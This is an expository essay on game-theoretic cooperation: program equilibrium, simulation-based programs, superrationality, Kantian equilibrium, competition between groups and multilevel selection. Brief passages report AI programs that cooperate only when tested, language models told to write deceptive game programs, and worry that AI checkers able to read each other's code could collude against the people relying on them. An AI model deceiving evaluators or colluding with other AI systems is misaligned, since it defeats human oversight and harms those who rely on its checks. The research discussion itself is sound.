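The outcome depends on which statement the programs try to prove. Suppose a program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. The same argument, with the two actions swapped, shows that two such programs would prove that both defect, and would then defect, even though their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved that when this program meets a version of FairBot that searches only for proofs up to a fixed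 length, FairBot defects and the other program cooperates. They checked their proofs by computer.

FairBot as first described would need to search through infinitely many proofs. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that two FairBots still cooperate if they search only proofs up to a large enough length. Barasz and colleagues concede that even this search might take too long to be practical. The programs must also be able to prove things about each other's code, which may rule out large neural networks.

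Like tit-for-tat, FairBot cooperates with unconditional cooperators, so it is open to the same indirect invasion by defectors. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot is harder to undermine because it cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector. It therefore exploits unconditional cooperators, and they die out. But PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate with each other, so FairBot could still replace PrudentBot by drift, and unconditional cooperators could then return.

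### Cooperation by simulation

A program could instead run the other program and copy what it does. If both programs do this, each runs the other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this by having the program cooperate with a small probability ε without running the other program, and otherwise run it and copy its choice. Oesterheld compares this unconditional cooperation to tit-for-tat's first move.

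With ε = 1%, the first program usually runs the second, which usually runs the first again, and so on for about 99 runs on average. Eventually one of them cooperates without running the other. Each program up the chain then copies that choice, so both players' programs cooperate.

An unconditional defector gets 1.75 when the other program cooperates outright, which happens with probability ε, and 1 otherwise. Her average payoff is less than the 1.5 she would get from mutual cooperation as long as ε is below two-thirds. A smaller ε protects better against defectors but takes longer, since the number of runs is roughly 1/ε. The program must be able to run the other player's code, but neither program has to understand how the other works.

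The programs respond to various opponents as follows.

| Program | Exact copy | Reworded copy | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Simulation | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects, except with probability ε |

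*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that the last three programs also cooperate with one another, if PrudentBot allows for the simulating program's occasional unconditional cooperation. Players who want to cooperate therefore don't need to agree on the exact text of a program, or even on the method it uses to decide. None of the three cooperates with the exact-match program, however.

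### More than two programs

Barasz and colleagues left games with more than two players as an open problem, mainly because coalitions might bargain. But the argument from Löb's theorem still works for n programs if each contributes when it can prove that all the others will. One can then prove that if there is a proof that everyone contributes, everyone does. By Löb's theorem, there is therefore a proof that everyone contributes, so they all do.

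If a single program defects, or the others can't analyse it, none of the others will contribute, much as one refusal blocks a contract that everyone must sign.

Requiring only most of the others to contribute would let agents free-ride, as happened with tolerant reciprocators. The programs also can't exempt those they can't read, because a free-rider would then submit an unreadable program.

The share of the group that must stop contributing to deter a free-rider depends on the payoffs. In a group of a thousand with r = 2, a free-rider gains 0.998 and loses 0.002 for each contribution that another player withholds, so 499 others must stop contributing in response. With r/n = 0.5, she gains 0.5 by free-riding and loses 0.5 for each contribution withheld, so only one other player must stop. If withholding contributions is the only punishment available, these numbers are the same however the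 programs are written.

Simulation has a further problem when there are more than two players. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that if each of three programs runs both of the others, the simulations multiply faster than they end. If each program contributes without running the others only 1% of the time (ε = 1%), the chance that the simulations ever finish is about 1%. In a group of a thousand, programs that ran all the others would be sure to finish only if they contributed outright about 99.9% of the time, so they would pose almost no threat to free-riders.

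One solution is for each program to run just one of the others, chosen at random, and copy it. Cooper and colleagues show that this works in a three-player prisoner's dilemma if ε is at most one-third. Extending their calculation to a thousand players with r = 2 gives a maximum ε of about 0.1%, because a defection usually has to pass through many programs before it reaches a given one. Each chain then takes about a thousand runs. With r/n = 0.5, ε can be almost one half, so a chain can finish after a run or two.

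This method doesn't reveal who defected first, which matters in games where players can punish individuals. A program may detect that another program defected but be unable to determine whether the defection was free-riding or punishment of a third player.

Cooper and colleagues' main proposal gets around both problems by making the programs simulate a repeated game:

- Every program reads the same sequence of random numbers and counts how many come before the first one below ε. This count is its time step.
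- At step zero, it acts without looking at anyone.
- At any later step, it runs all the programs, including itself, but removes numbers from the start of the sequence it gives them. They therefore act as if they were at earlier steps, and the simulations must eventually reach step zero.
- It now has a history of what everyone did at each earlier step, and it responds as a player in a repeated game would.

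With this method, the folk theorem carries over from repeated games to a single round. The chance of reaching another step, 1 − ε, replaces the discount factor δ. People can choose ε, unlike their own patience. In the public goods game, the programs can use "never again", and the threshold for 1 − ε is the same as for δ.

The simulations are manageable if each program stores its results. Otherwise, a program repeats the same simulations so often that its average running time is infinite for small ε. With storage, a program in a group of a thousand with ε = 1% needs about 99,000 runs on average, or 99 steps of a thousand programs each.

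Sharing random numbers requires some coordination, but programs don't need shared random numbers to cooperate in the public goods game. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs with separate random numbers can sustain the same kind of cooperation when each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, as a contribution does in that game.

Simulation without shared random numbers fails in some games where punishers have to act together. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates can split their treasure fairly or try to run off with more than their share, and stopping one pirate requires both of the others to hire lawyers. If a pirate's program defects only some of the time, the other two programs often disagree about whether it will, so only one hires a lawyer, which achieves nothing. They prove that simulation can't sustain full cooperation in this game without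 shared random numbers.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (2023) also makes simulation work for more than two players, and allows for players who have private information and can choose to disclose it.

### When the code is hidden or misleading

All these results assume that the code a player shows is the code that runs, and that she can't override its output. If she can secretly replace her program, the others have only her promise that she will run the one they read.

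Duclaux and colleagues make this precise for two players. They assume that each player can make her program take any action without changing what the other program observes, and prove that if the players don't randomise over programs, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players therefore defect. Testing a program doesn't solve the problem if the program can tell a test from the real game, because it could cooperate only when tested.

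Even partial information about another program can help agents cooperate. In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, each program learned only that its opponent was one of a set of possible programs. The more the programs could learn about each other, the more cooperation was possible in equilibrium, and the more of it emerged when successful programs spread. But the researchers haven't shown that more transparency helps in every game.

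Someone therefore has to guarantee that programs are genuine. In Tennenholtz's setup, a shared computer runs them all, and its operator would have some of the power of Hume's magistrates. Without such a guarantee, players may advertise cooperation they don't intend. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched each other's code for particular words. He thinks the winner contained the right words but defected anyway.

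Language models can already write such programs and understand those written by others. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would always cooperate with a cooperator for ten rounds. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' names were hidden, and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. Newer models would probably do better, but large groups need far higher accuracy. If a model judges each program correctly 88% of the time and its errors are independent, it would judge all nine others in a group of ten correctly only 32% of the time.

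Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play each other and revise them after seeing the opponent's previous code. The researchers told some copies to avoid deception, some to use it where it helped, and some just to maximise their payoffs. In an evolutionary analysis of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an honest population and a deceptive population were each stable. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, the payoff maximisers took over.

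This is weak evidence for program equilibrium, because each match lasted ten rounds and the programs could cooperate through something like tit-for-tat. They increasingly relied on the history of play, and analysed their opponents' code less after the first match. All the games had only two players.

Institutions can also make themselves partly readable, through published laws and binding policies. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of sellers who promise to match their competitors' prices. If they all do so, charging the monopoly price becomes a dominant strategy for each, and the sellers cooperate at their customers' expense. Duclaux and colleagues similarly worry that AI agents assigned to check each other's work may find it easier to collude against the people relying on them if they can read one another.

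### Commitment races

As in repeated games, many outcomes are equilibria, including unfair ones. Oesterheld gives an example in which one player cooperates 60% of the time and the other always does. With r = 1.5, the first gets 1.6 and the second gets 1.2. The second player accepts this because the first player's program defects if she submits any other program, which would leave her with at most 1.

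So far the players have submitted their programs simultaneously. If one can commit earlier, she can choose the 60% program, and the other must then accept it or get less. This creates a commitment race, in which each player wants to commit first, even before thinking carefully or reading anyone else's code. If both commit to demanding the larger share, their programs defect on each other and each player gets 1, when both could have had 1.5.

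In a larger group, more people have a reason to race to commit first. Among a thousand players with r = 2, up to 499 can commit to never contributing, and the other 501 still gain slightly by contributing. But if 500 players commit at the same moment, the rest no longer gain by contributing.

Players could try to discourage this by submitting programs that refuse any unequal arrangement, even at a loss to themselves. That works only if the others read those programs before making their own commitments. The players also need to agree on what counts as equal, which is harder when some value the good more than others do. Oesterheld says that even in simple games it's unclear how severely a program should punish another for cooperating slightly less than it should. If programs punish too lightly, players will demand a little more than their share, but if they punish too heavily, a small disagreement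 about fairness could end cooperation.

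## Cooperating because others reason the same way

Programs that can read each other's code can cooperate because each can check what the other will do. Hume's owners can't read each other's minds, but if they all think alike, each may be able to predict the others by working out what he would do himself. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality, which means choosing on the assumption that others who reason the same way will make the same choice. Agents who cooperate for this reason don't need to meet again, keep records, punish anyone or sign anything.

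### Hofstadter's twenty friends

In 1983, Hofstadter asked twenty friends to choose once, without consulting anyone, whether to cooperate or defect in a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other nineteen (*Metamagical Themas*, 1985). Two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Everyone would get $57 if all twenty cooperated and $19 if all defected. A lone defector would get $95.

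Hofstadter thought the problem should work like arithmetic. Two schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither influences the other. If reasoning alone determines what to do in this game, it must give all twenty people the same answer. Then either everyone cooperates and gets $57 each, or everyone defects and gets $19 each, and everyone prefers $57. The players must also expect one another to see this, expect one another to expect it, and so on.

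Fourteen friends defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. (*Defining and Starting to Scale Cooperation* reports six cooperators out of 14, which confuses the number of defectors with the number of players.) Robert Axelrod, who ran the tournament that made tit-for-tat famous, was one of the defectors. None of the cooperators Hofstadter quotes gave his argument as their reason. One tossed a coin, and another didn't want a magazine to name him as a defector.

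The trial shows that intelligent people don't automatically reason as Hofstadter hoped, and they may have been right not to. Suppose one friend accepted his argument, and the friends who didn't accept it would cooperate 30% of the time whatever she did. She would gain by cooperating only if at least eight of the other nineteen also accepted it.

### How much correlation is enough

Players don't have to think exactly alike for this argument to work. Suppose a player in the public goods game believes that each of the others is more likely to contribute if she does, by an amount ρ. If she contributes, she gives up one unit and gets back r/n of it. She can also expect ρ(n − 1) more contributions from the others, each worth r/n to her. Contributing therefore pays if

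(r/n) × (1 + ρ(n − 1)) ≥ 1,

which rearranges to

ρ ≥ (n − r) / (r(n − 1)).

This threshold is the same as the one for the discount factor δ under "never again", so it approaches 1/r as the group grows if r is fixed. With r/n = 0.5, a correlation of 0.1% is enough in a group of a thousand.

Only the average correlation matters. In a group of a thousand with r = 2, a player breaks even by contributing if 499 of the others are certain to make the same choice as her and the other 500 ignore the argument.

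Philosophers disagree about whether she should count this correlation. Under causal decision theory, she should judge an act by its effects. Her contribution doesn't cause anyone else to contribute, so with a thousand players and r = 2 she loses 0.998 by contributing. Under evidential decision theory, she should judge an act by what she could expect if she learned that she had done it. If ρ is 0.6, contributing leaves her about 0.2 better off.

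The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) compares this to Newcomb's problem. You can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if he expected you to take only that one, and nothing if he expected you to take both. People who take only the closed box usually end up much richer, but the contents are already fixed, so taking both gives you $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains. Both choices still have committed defenders.

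In experiments that the encyclopedia cites, real twins cooperate with each other more than strangers do, but apparently not because they reason in this way.

### "I am just me"

In *Why all the fuss?*, the economist Binmore (2015) considers the standard case for defecting in the prisoner's dilemma obviously correct. He recalls that when he misbehaved as a child, his mother would ask what would happen if everybody behaved like that, and he would silently object, "I am not everybody; I am just me." One of Hofstadter's friends reasoned in much the same way and defected because his choice wasn't going to affect anybody else's.

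Hofstadter replies that when a child corrects her answer to a division problem, she also changes her mind about what the other children have written, though their answers stay the same. Likewise, a player who decides to cooperate should now expect the others to have cooperated. A causal decision theorist can accept this and still defect, because defecting earns more no matter how many others have cooperated. Hofstadter's reply shows that the argument doesn't require one player's choice to affect the others' choices, but it doesn't show that evidence about those choices is a reason to act.

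Binmore has also objected that the argument considers only outcomes in which both players do the same thing, which turns two separate choices into one collective choice. Sasidevan and Sinha (2015) try to answer him in *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas*. In their "co-action equilibrium", players in the same position choose the same probability of cooperating, but each then acts on a separate random draw, so their actions may differ.

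Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 10 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Players who each cooperate two-thirds of the time then get 3.67 on average, more than the 3 they would get by always cooperating. In the public goods game, they would always contribute.

This doesn't really answer Binmore, since the players still can't choose different probabilities. Hofstadter had already considered letting superrational players roll dice, so this also isn't the first solution to allow probabilistic cooperation in a single round, contrary to what Sasidevan and Sinha believe.

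Another difficulty is that a player who concludes that everyone will cooperate can see that she would gain by defecting. Hofstadter answers that the others will see this too, so they would all defect and do worse than if they had all cooperated. That answer works for exact copies. But if the players are only similar, some may take the extra step from expecting cooperation to defecting while others don't, and a player who takes it needs to consider only how many others will take it with her.

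In a group of a thousand with r = 2, a contributor gains by defecting if fewer than 499 others defect with her. A clever minority could therefore stop contributing, and then another could. Once fewer than 500 like-minded contributors remained, they too would do better if they all kept their units.

### Being disposed to cooperate

In *How I learned to stop worrying and love the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the philosopher Gauthier (2015) rejects Binmore's view that defecting is rational. He recommends "constrained maximisation", a disposition to cooperate with people who share it and defect against everyone else. Someone with this disposition can benefit from cooperation that others would refuse her if they expected her to defect. Gauthier argues that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is also rational to act on it, even when defecting would benefit her more at the time.

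People must be able to recognise this disposition in one another, at least some of the time. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with r = 1.5, assume that two constrained maximisers both defect if they fail to recognise each other. If half the population are constrained maximisers, they do better than unconditional defectors only if they are more than twice as likely to recognise each other as to mistake a defector for one of themselves. If they make up only a tenth of the population, they must be more than six times as likely.

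The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why anyone should expect a player to carry out an intention when she would gain by ignoring it. A program may be unable to depart from its code, but a person can sincerely intend to cooperate and then change her mind. In a large public goods game, she must also judge the dispositions of hundreds of people instead of one.

In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2014) consider players who fear that others will detect their intentions. If a player who meant to cooperate decides to defect instead, she believes that each of the others will notice with probability α and defect too. She expects each of them to cooperate with probability β if she cooperates or if they don't notice her switch. In the prisoner's dilemma, she should cooperate if αβ times the benefit of receiving help is at least as large as what she loses by giving it.

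Applied to the public goods game, these assumptions give the same correlation threshold as before, with ρ equal to αβ. Here a decision to defect would cause others to defect, so even a causal decision theorist should take it into account. But if r = 2 and β = 0.8, a player in a group of a thousand must believe that each of the others has at least a 62% chance of noticing her change of mind for cooperation to be worthwhile.

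Capraro and Halpern suggest that people learn to expect this in everyday life and wrongly carry the belief into anonymous experiments. The mistake may help explain why people cooperate, but it is a poor basis for cooperation among highly intelligent agents, who might notice it.

### Kantian equilibrium

The economist John Roemer gives a different account of cooperation, named after Immanuel Kant, who argued that we should act only on rules we could want everyone to follow. In the simplest kind of Kantian equilibrium, each player chooses the action she would want all players to take. In the public goods game, that means contributing whenever r is greater than 1. In the earlier climate treaty example, 200 identical countries would together cut emissions by 40,000 units, as much as if they had all signed the treaty.

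When players differ, they may not agree on one action they want everyone to take. Roemer therefore also considers an equilibrium in which no player wants everyone to increase or reduce their contributions by the same percentage. Suppose one of Hume's two neighbours values each metre of ditch at 9 and the other values it at 4, and digging *a* metres costs either of them *a*²/2.

| | First neighbour | Second neighbour |
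|---|---|---|
| Metres dug in the Nash equilibrium | 9 | 4 |
| Metres dug in the Kantian equilibrium | 15 | 10 |
| Payoff in the Nash equilibrium | 76.5 | 44 |
| Payoff in the Kantian equilibrium | 112.5 | 50 |

Both neighbours do better in the Kantian equilibrium, and the one who values the ditch more digs more of it. But if the second neighbour digs 10 metres, the first can raise his payoff to 130.5 by digging only 9. Roemer thinks people choose in the Kantian way out of solidarity when they trust others to do the same, so it is an ethic they could share rather than something self-interest requires. He doesn't claim that one neighbour's digging makes the other's more likely.

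### Larger and more varied groups

Unlike most other ways of sustaining cooperation, symmetry doesn't require agents to watch each other, so identical agents could cooperate in a group of any size. But larger groups usually contain more varied people. Hofstadter thought that people underestimate how typical they are, and that a person's own behaviour is a sample of everyone's.

A player's own choice is weaker evidence about others, though, once she has seen what many people do. Suppose she starts out considering every share of contributors from 0 to 100% equally likely. If she contributes, she should put the chance that the next person contributes at two-thirds, and if she doesn't, at one-third. The difference, ρ, is one-third. After she has seen what 100 other people do, ρ drops to about 1%. In a group of a thousand, that is far too low to justify contributing if r = 2, but nearly ten times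 what is needed if r/n = 0.5.

Being a typical member of a population therefore links an agent's choice to other members' choices much more weakly than sharing a line of reasoning does. The weaker link can still be enough to justify cooperating when the benefits of cooperation grow with the size of the group.

Doubts about the others can also make cooperation harder in larger groups. Hofstadter's friend Robert Wolf, a mathematician, imagined twenty people who each have a button. Anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody presses, they all get $1,000, but if even one person does, those who held back get nothing. If the others decide independently, holding back is worthwhile only if each of them is at least 89% likely to do the same. With a thousand people, this rises to 99.8%.

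A player who feels a slight doubt may realise that the others probably feel it too, which gives her more reason to press the button. The others can reason the same way. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt" and suspected that brilliant logicians would be more prone to it than slower thinkers. If so, intelligence could make cooperation harder, because agents who reason the same way may all panic.

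Hofstadter then tried a larger group, the readers of *Scientific American*. He offered a prize of $1 million divided by the total number of entries, and anyone could claim as many entries as they liked. He estimated that about 10,000 readers thought seriously about the problem. If they had all been superrational, each would have rolled a die with 6,667 sides and submitted a single entry only if a particular number came up. The expected prize would then have been nearly $520,000.

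Over 2,000 people replied. More than half of them asked for a single entry, but 14 asked for a googolplex (a 1 followed by a googol of zeros), which reduced the prize to practically nothing. One such reply would have been enough, so this lottery was much more fragile than a public goods game.

### Strong agents and weak ones

Hofstadter's argument relies on players being in the same position, but agents often differ in power. In online discussions of advanced AI, some people argue that even a strong agent should cooperate with weaker ones, because it may one day meet a stronger one. If agents at every level treat those below them well, each can hope for the same from those above. An agent could work out this rule and follow it without meeting the others.

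Critics object that nothing enforces the rule. If a strong agent destroys a weak one, the weak one is still gone even if a stronger agent later punishes the destroyer. The strongest agent of all has nobody to fear, so it has no reason to follow the rule. The second-strongest can't expect the strongest to spare it, so it has no reason to follow the rule either, and the argument continues down to the weakest. Cooperation unravels in the same way in a repeated game when players know which round is the last.

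Defenders reply that in a universe almost 14 billion years old, no agent can be sure that it is the strongest. This does block the unravelling, just as an open-ended future does in a repeated game. But an agent gains by sparing the weak only if

chance of meeting a stronger agent × increase in the chance of mercy × what mercy is worth > cost of sparing the weak.

It is doubtful that showing mercy to weaker agents makes a stronger agent more likely to show mercy in return. If the stronger agent would be merciful anyway, or would never be, the weaker one's past behaviour makes no difference. That behaviour can matter only if the stronger agent can find out about it. The rule therefore depends on reputation, and an agent that has destroyed its victims may be the only one left to report what happened.

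### Agents who will never meet

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) applies superrationality to agents too far apart to affect one another. A large or infinite universe probably contains many agents who reason much as we do but want different things. If we give some weight to their goals, that is evidence that they give some weight to ours. Philosophers now call this evidential cooperation in large worlds.

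Forethought claims that agents who reason the same way have no incentive to free-ride on each other. If an agent spends a dollar on her own projects, the agents whose decisions match hers have probably done the same, so she can't expect them to pay for the common good while she doesn't. Forethought adds that this applies even to a dictator, who would have nobody on Earth to share the cost with.

The size of the universe matters so much because the correlation threshold falls as the number of agents grows. In Forethought's earlier example of ten billion people who value their own projects five billion times as much as a common good, r is 2, so each person needs a correlation of about one half with the others. If 10³⁰ agents across the universe weigh the two the same way, a correlation of 5 × 10⁻²¹ is enough.

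The claim rests on several assumptions:

- Huge numbers of agents exist whose decisions correlate with ours, and they accept evidential reasoning.
- Many of them value the same common good.
- Far fewer of them share our private goals. If an agent's counterparts all wanted what she wants for herself, their spending on it would benefit her too, and she would gain much less by switching to the common good. Forethought's writers disagree about how often agents who decide alike also share private goals.

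Agents whose decisions don't correlate with anyone else's can still free-ride. And when the correlation needed to justify contributing is so small, we need to be confident that it is positive on average, because a negative correlation of the same size would be a reason not to contribute. We can't check this by observing the other agents, because we can never reach them.

In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) analyses agents who trade by spending some of their resources on each other's goals. The gains from this trade can shrink quickly as agents become less confident that possible partners exist. In a version of one of his examples, two kinds of agent have different goals, and the value of spending on either goal rises with the square root of the amount spent.

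| Share of agents that each kind believes to be of the other kind | Gain from the best trade |
|---|---|
| 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.6% |

The gains fall more slowly if extra spending on a goal loses its value faster, because agents then give up less by sharing.

Treutlein uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium, in which each player does what is best given the evidence her own action gives about the others' actions. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is one such equilibrium. But Treutlein also proves a kind of folk theorem: any outcome that makes some players better off than a Nash equilibrium, and none worse off, is also a dependency equilibrium. The agents therefore have many possible compromises, and they can't discuss which to choose. He suggests that they might all settle on the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for dividing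 the gains from an agreement, because plausible principles support it.

Even then, some agents may do better by leaving the compromise and cooperating only among themselves. Suppose each agent's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the others. If agents who leave expect the rest to keep cooperating efficiently with each other, but in the way that is worst for those who left, there is always some compromise that no group would gain by leaving. If the rest would instead go back to pursuing their own goals, there may be no such compromise.

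## Competition between groups, and the argument that competition wins in the long run

Agents who have found a way to cooperate may still have to compete with others who care only about winning. Hume's owners may soon lose their meadow if they spend part of each year on music and festivals while the people in the next valley make weapons. Some writers conclude that competition will eventually destroy everything people value except competitive strength.

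### The argument that competition wins

The blogger Scott Alexander made this argument famous in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), named after a god to whom people supposedly sacrificed their children for victory in war. In one of his examples, a few rats reach an island with plenty of food, where they live easily and make art. They multiply until the island can't feed any more. Some rats then give up art to spend more time looking for food, and more of their young survive. Eventually no rat makes art, and any that take it up again soon die out. They might all prefer the old way of life, but no single rat can bring it back by behaving differently.

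Something similar may already have happened to humans. Farming feeds more people from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers tended to win when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, even though early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases. Assadi uses this example in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* to introduce the idea of an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen.

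In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson applies the argument to hypothetical space settlers who build colonies around stars and then launch ships towards more distant ones. If nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed stars, only settlers who keep up the highest sustainable speed will stay near the frontier. Anyone who stops to use a star's resources for something other than expansion falls behind.

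The argument relies on five premises:

- Some agents sacrifice more for competitive strength than others do.
- Their descendants or imitators make the same sacrifice.
- The sacrifice gives them a large enough advantage, for long enough, to displace everyone else.
- Agents have no slack, meaning that they can't spend anything on other goals and still survive.
- Nobody can stop all the competitors from making the sacrifice.

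### How well the premises hold

Even a small advantage is enough for a competitor to take over a population if the advantage lasts. The table shows how long the competitor takes to grow from 1% of the population to 99%.

| Advantage per generation | Generations needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 96 |
| 1% | 924 |
| 0.1% | 9,195 |

With human generations of 25 years, a practice with a 1% advantage would need about 23,000 years to take over, and few advantages last that long. Assadi points out that technology now changes too quickly for the practices best suited to one period to take over before the next begins. If technological progress eventually stops, there will be enough time for the best-suited practices to take over.

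Alexander thinks four things have so far kept the world from becoming as bad as his argument predicts: people have spare resources, exhausted workers produce little, businesses and politicians have to please customers and voters, and people sometimes coordinate. He expects technology to remove all of these except coordination.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, replies that real competition is rarely so intense. Most countries spend a reasonable share of their income on their armed forces, local governments often pass rules that businesses dislike, and farmers never completely replaced foragers. In his next post, *Perfect Competition*, he accepts that perfect competition destroys everything of value except what the agents are competing for. He concludes that competition must be imperfect, since the world still contains many other valuable things.

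Mowshowitz's reply is a good answer to people who despair about the present. But Alexander already agrees that the present leaves room for art and love, which he thinks is a temporary result of unusual wealth. Mowshowitz also concedes that his reply wouldn't hold against superhuman AI or another extremely powerful optimiser.

Another reply, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, argues that Alexander treats people as completely selfish, and that making them 95% selfish would change the outcome. Suppose this means that people weigh everyone else's payoffs a twentieth as much as their own. In the public goods game with r/n fixed at 0.5, they will contribute in groups of 21 or more, because each contribution helps so many others. With r fixed at 2, they won't contribute in large groups, because they would give up almost a whole unit for a benefit to others that they value at only about 0.1. Even where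 slight altruism is enough to make people contribute, completely selfish people still earn more than their altruistic neighbours, so the reply doesn't answer an argument about who survives.

A more promising reply is that settlers can have other goals without being selected against, as long as they delay using resources on them. A settler who wants to fill the galaxy with art could travel as fast as her rivals and leave the art until no unclaimed stars remain. This works if the race ends before her descendants stop wanting the art. *Space races* notes that Hanson assumes short journeys and therefore many generations of settlers. If ships can travel much further at a time, there are fewer generations, so competition has less opportunity to change what settlers want.

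Digital minds could either strengthen or weaken the argument. Assadi suggests that they might copy and modify themselves easily, which would let them evolve quickly. But they might also preserve their goals exactly and restore earlier versions of themselves if those goals drifted, which would leave little variation for selection to act on.

The first three premises are plausible over a long enough period. Spare resources can protect people who don't want to compete, but if others put theirs into growth, the non-competitors' share of the population still shrinks, and so does their ability to defend themselves. The argument therefore depends most on the premise that nobody can restrain all the competitors. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) himself says that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate.

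Competition between groups may favour cooperation within them. A group that can organise three hundred fighters will probably defeat one whose members each hope that somebody else will fight.

### How cooperators can lose everywhere and still gain overall

Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, one with 80 cooperators and the other with 20. On average, each person leaves 1 descendant plus half the fraction of cooperators in their group, but cooperators leave 0.1 fewer because cooperating takes effort. Descendants behave like their parents.

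| | First group | Second group | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Descendants per cooperator | 1.3 | 1.0 | – |
| Descendants per defector | 1.4 | 1.1 | – |
| Cooperators in the next generation | 104 of 132 | 20 of 108 | 124 of 240 |
| Their share | 78.8% | 18.5% | 51.7% |

Defectors do better than cooperators in both groups, so the share of cooperators falls in each. But the overall share of cooperators rises from 50% to 51.7%, because the group with more cooperators grows faster.

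In 1970, the geneticist George Price published an equation that separates these two effects:

change in overall share = Cov(W, p)/W̄ + E(W × Δp)/W̄.

Here p is the share of cooperators in a group, Δp is the change in that share, W is the average number of descendants per member, and W̄ is the average of W over the whole population. The covariance, Cov, measures how strongly groups with more cooperators tend to grow faster. E is the average across groups, weighted by their starting size.

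If cooperators' shares had stayed at 80% and 20% while the groups grew to 132 and 108, cooperators would have made up 53% of the population. This gain of 3 percentage points is the first term. The second term is the decline in their share within each group, which takes away about 1.3 points and leaves a gain of about 1.7.

Biologists call this multilevel selection, because selection acts both on individuals within groups and on the groups themselves. The equation is true of any population, so it can't tell us whether cooperation will win. That depends on how different the groups are from one another. Let F be the share of the variation in behaviour that lies between groups. F is 0 if every group has the same mix of cooperators and defectors, and 1 if each group contains only one type. Cooperators then gain overall if

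F × benefit to the group > cost to the cooperator.

In the example, the benefit is 0.5 and the cost is 0.1, so F has to be above 20%, and it is 36%. If people in the public goods game leave descendants in proportion to their payoffs, the condition becomes F > 1/r.

| Group size | F must exceed this if r = 2 | F must exceed this if r/n = 0.5 | F if groups form at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
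| 100 | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

When r is less than n, randomly formed groups never differ enough from one another for cooperation to spread. But if r/n stays fixed, F, the share of variation that lies between groups, needs to be only slightly more than twice its random level, even in groups of a thousand. If r is instead fixed at 2, F must be at least half, which is unlikely in large groups whose members come and go.

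### Why the gain doesn't last

If the two groups in the example simply keep growing, cooperators reach 59% of the population in the eighth generation. By then most people belong to the first group, so its faster growth can do little more to raise the overall share of cooperators, and defectors are still spreading inside it. The share of cooperators falls back to 50% by the seventeenth generation and below 5% by the fiftieth.

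To prevent this decline, something has to keep creating differences between groups. A cooperative group might split and take over the territory of a less cooperative one, for example, or cooperators might leave to form new groups together. Mixing everyone and dividing them at random wouldn't help, because large groups formed this way would have almost the same share of cooperators.

Successful groups must also be able to expand. If each group's land can support only 100 people, the first group can't gain from having more descendants. Cooperators then fall to 78.8% of one group and 18.5% of the other, which brings their overall share down to 48.7%.

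Migration weakens the effect by making groups more alike. Suppose that before the first generation reproduces, 30% of each group is replaced by people drawn from the whole population. The groups then have 71% and 29% cooperators, F falls from 36% to about 18%, and cooperators lose ground overall. In a standard model by the geneticist Sewall Wright, F for genes that selection doesn't affect settles at about 1/(1 + 4M), where M is the number of migrants each group receives per generation. Five migrants per generation reduce F to about 5%, whatever the size of the group.

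Cultural differences can survive more migration than genetic ones, because newcomers often adopt local customs. The conformity that Henrich and Boyd studied would help keep groups different. Groups can also copy a successful neighbour's customs without anyone dying or moving, although they may copy the wrong ones. Supporters of cultural group selection, including Boyd and Richerson, think these differences between groups helped large-scale cooperation spread among humans.

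### How bodies suppress cheaters

Multicellular bodies are the most successful example of very large-scale cooperation. A human body has tens of trillions of cells, most of which will leave no descendants after the body dies. A cell that multiplies as fast as it can may do better than its neighbours for a while, and its descendants can form a cancer. Alexander uses cancer as an example of destructive competition, but Mowshowitz points out that almost no cells are cancerous.

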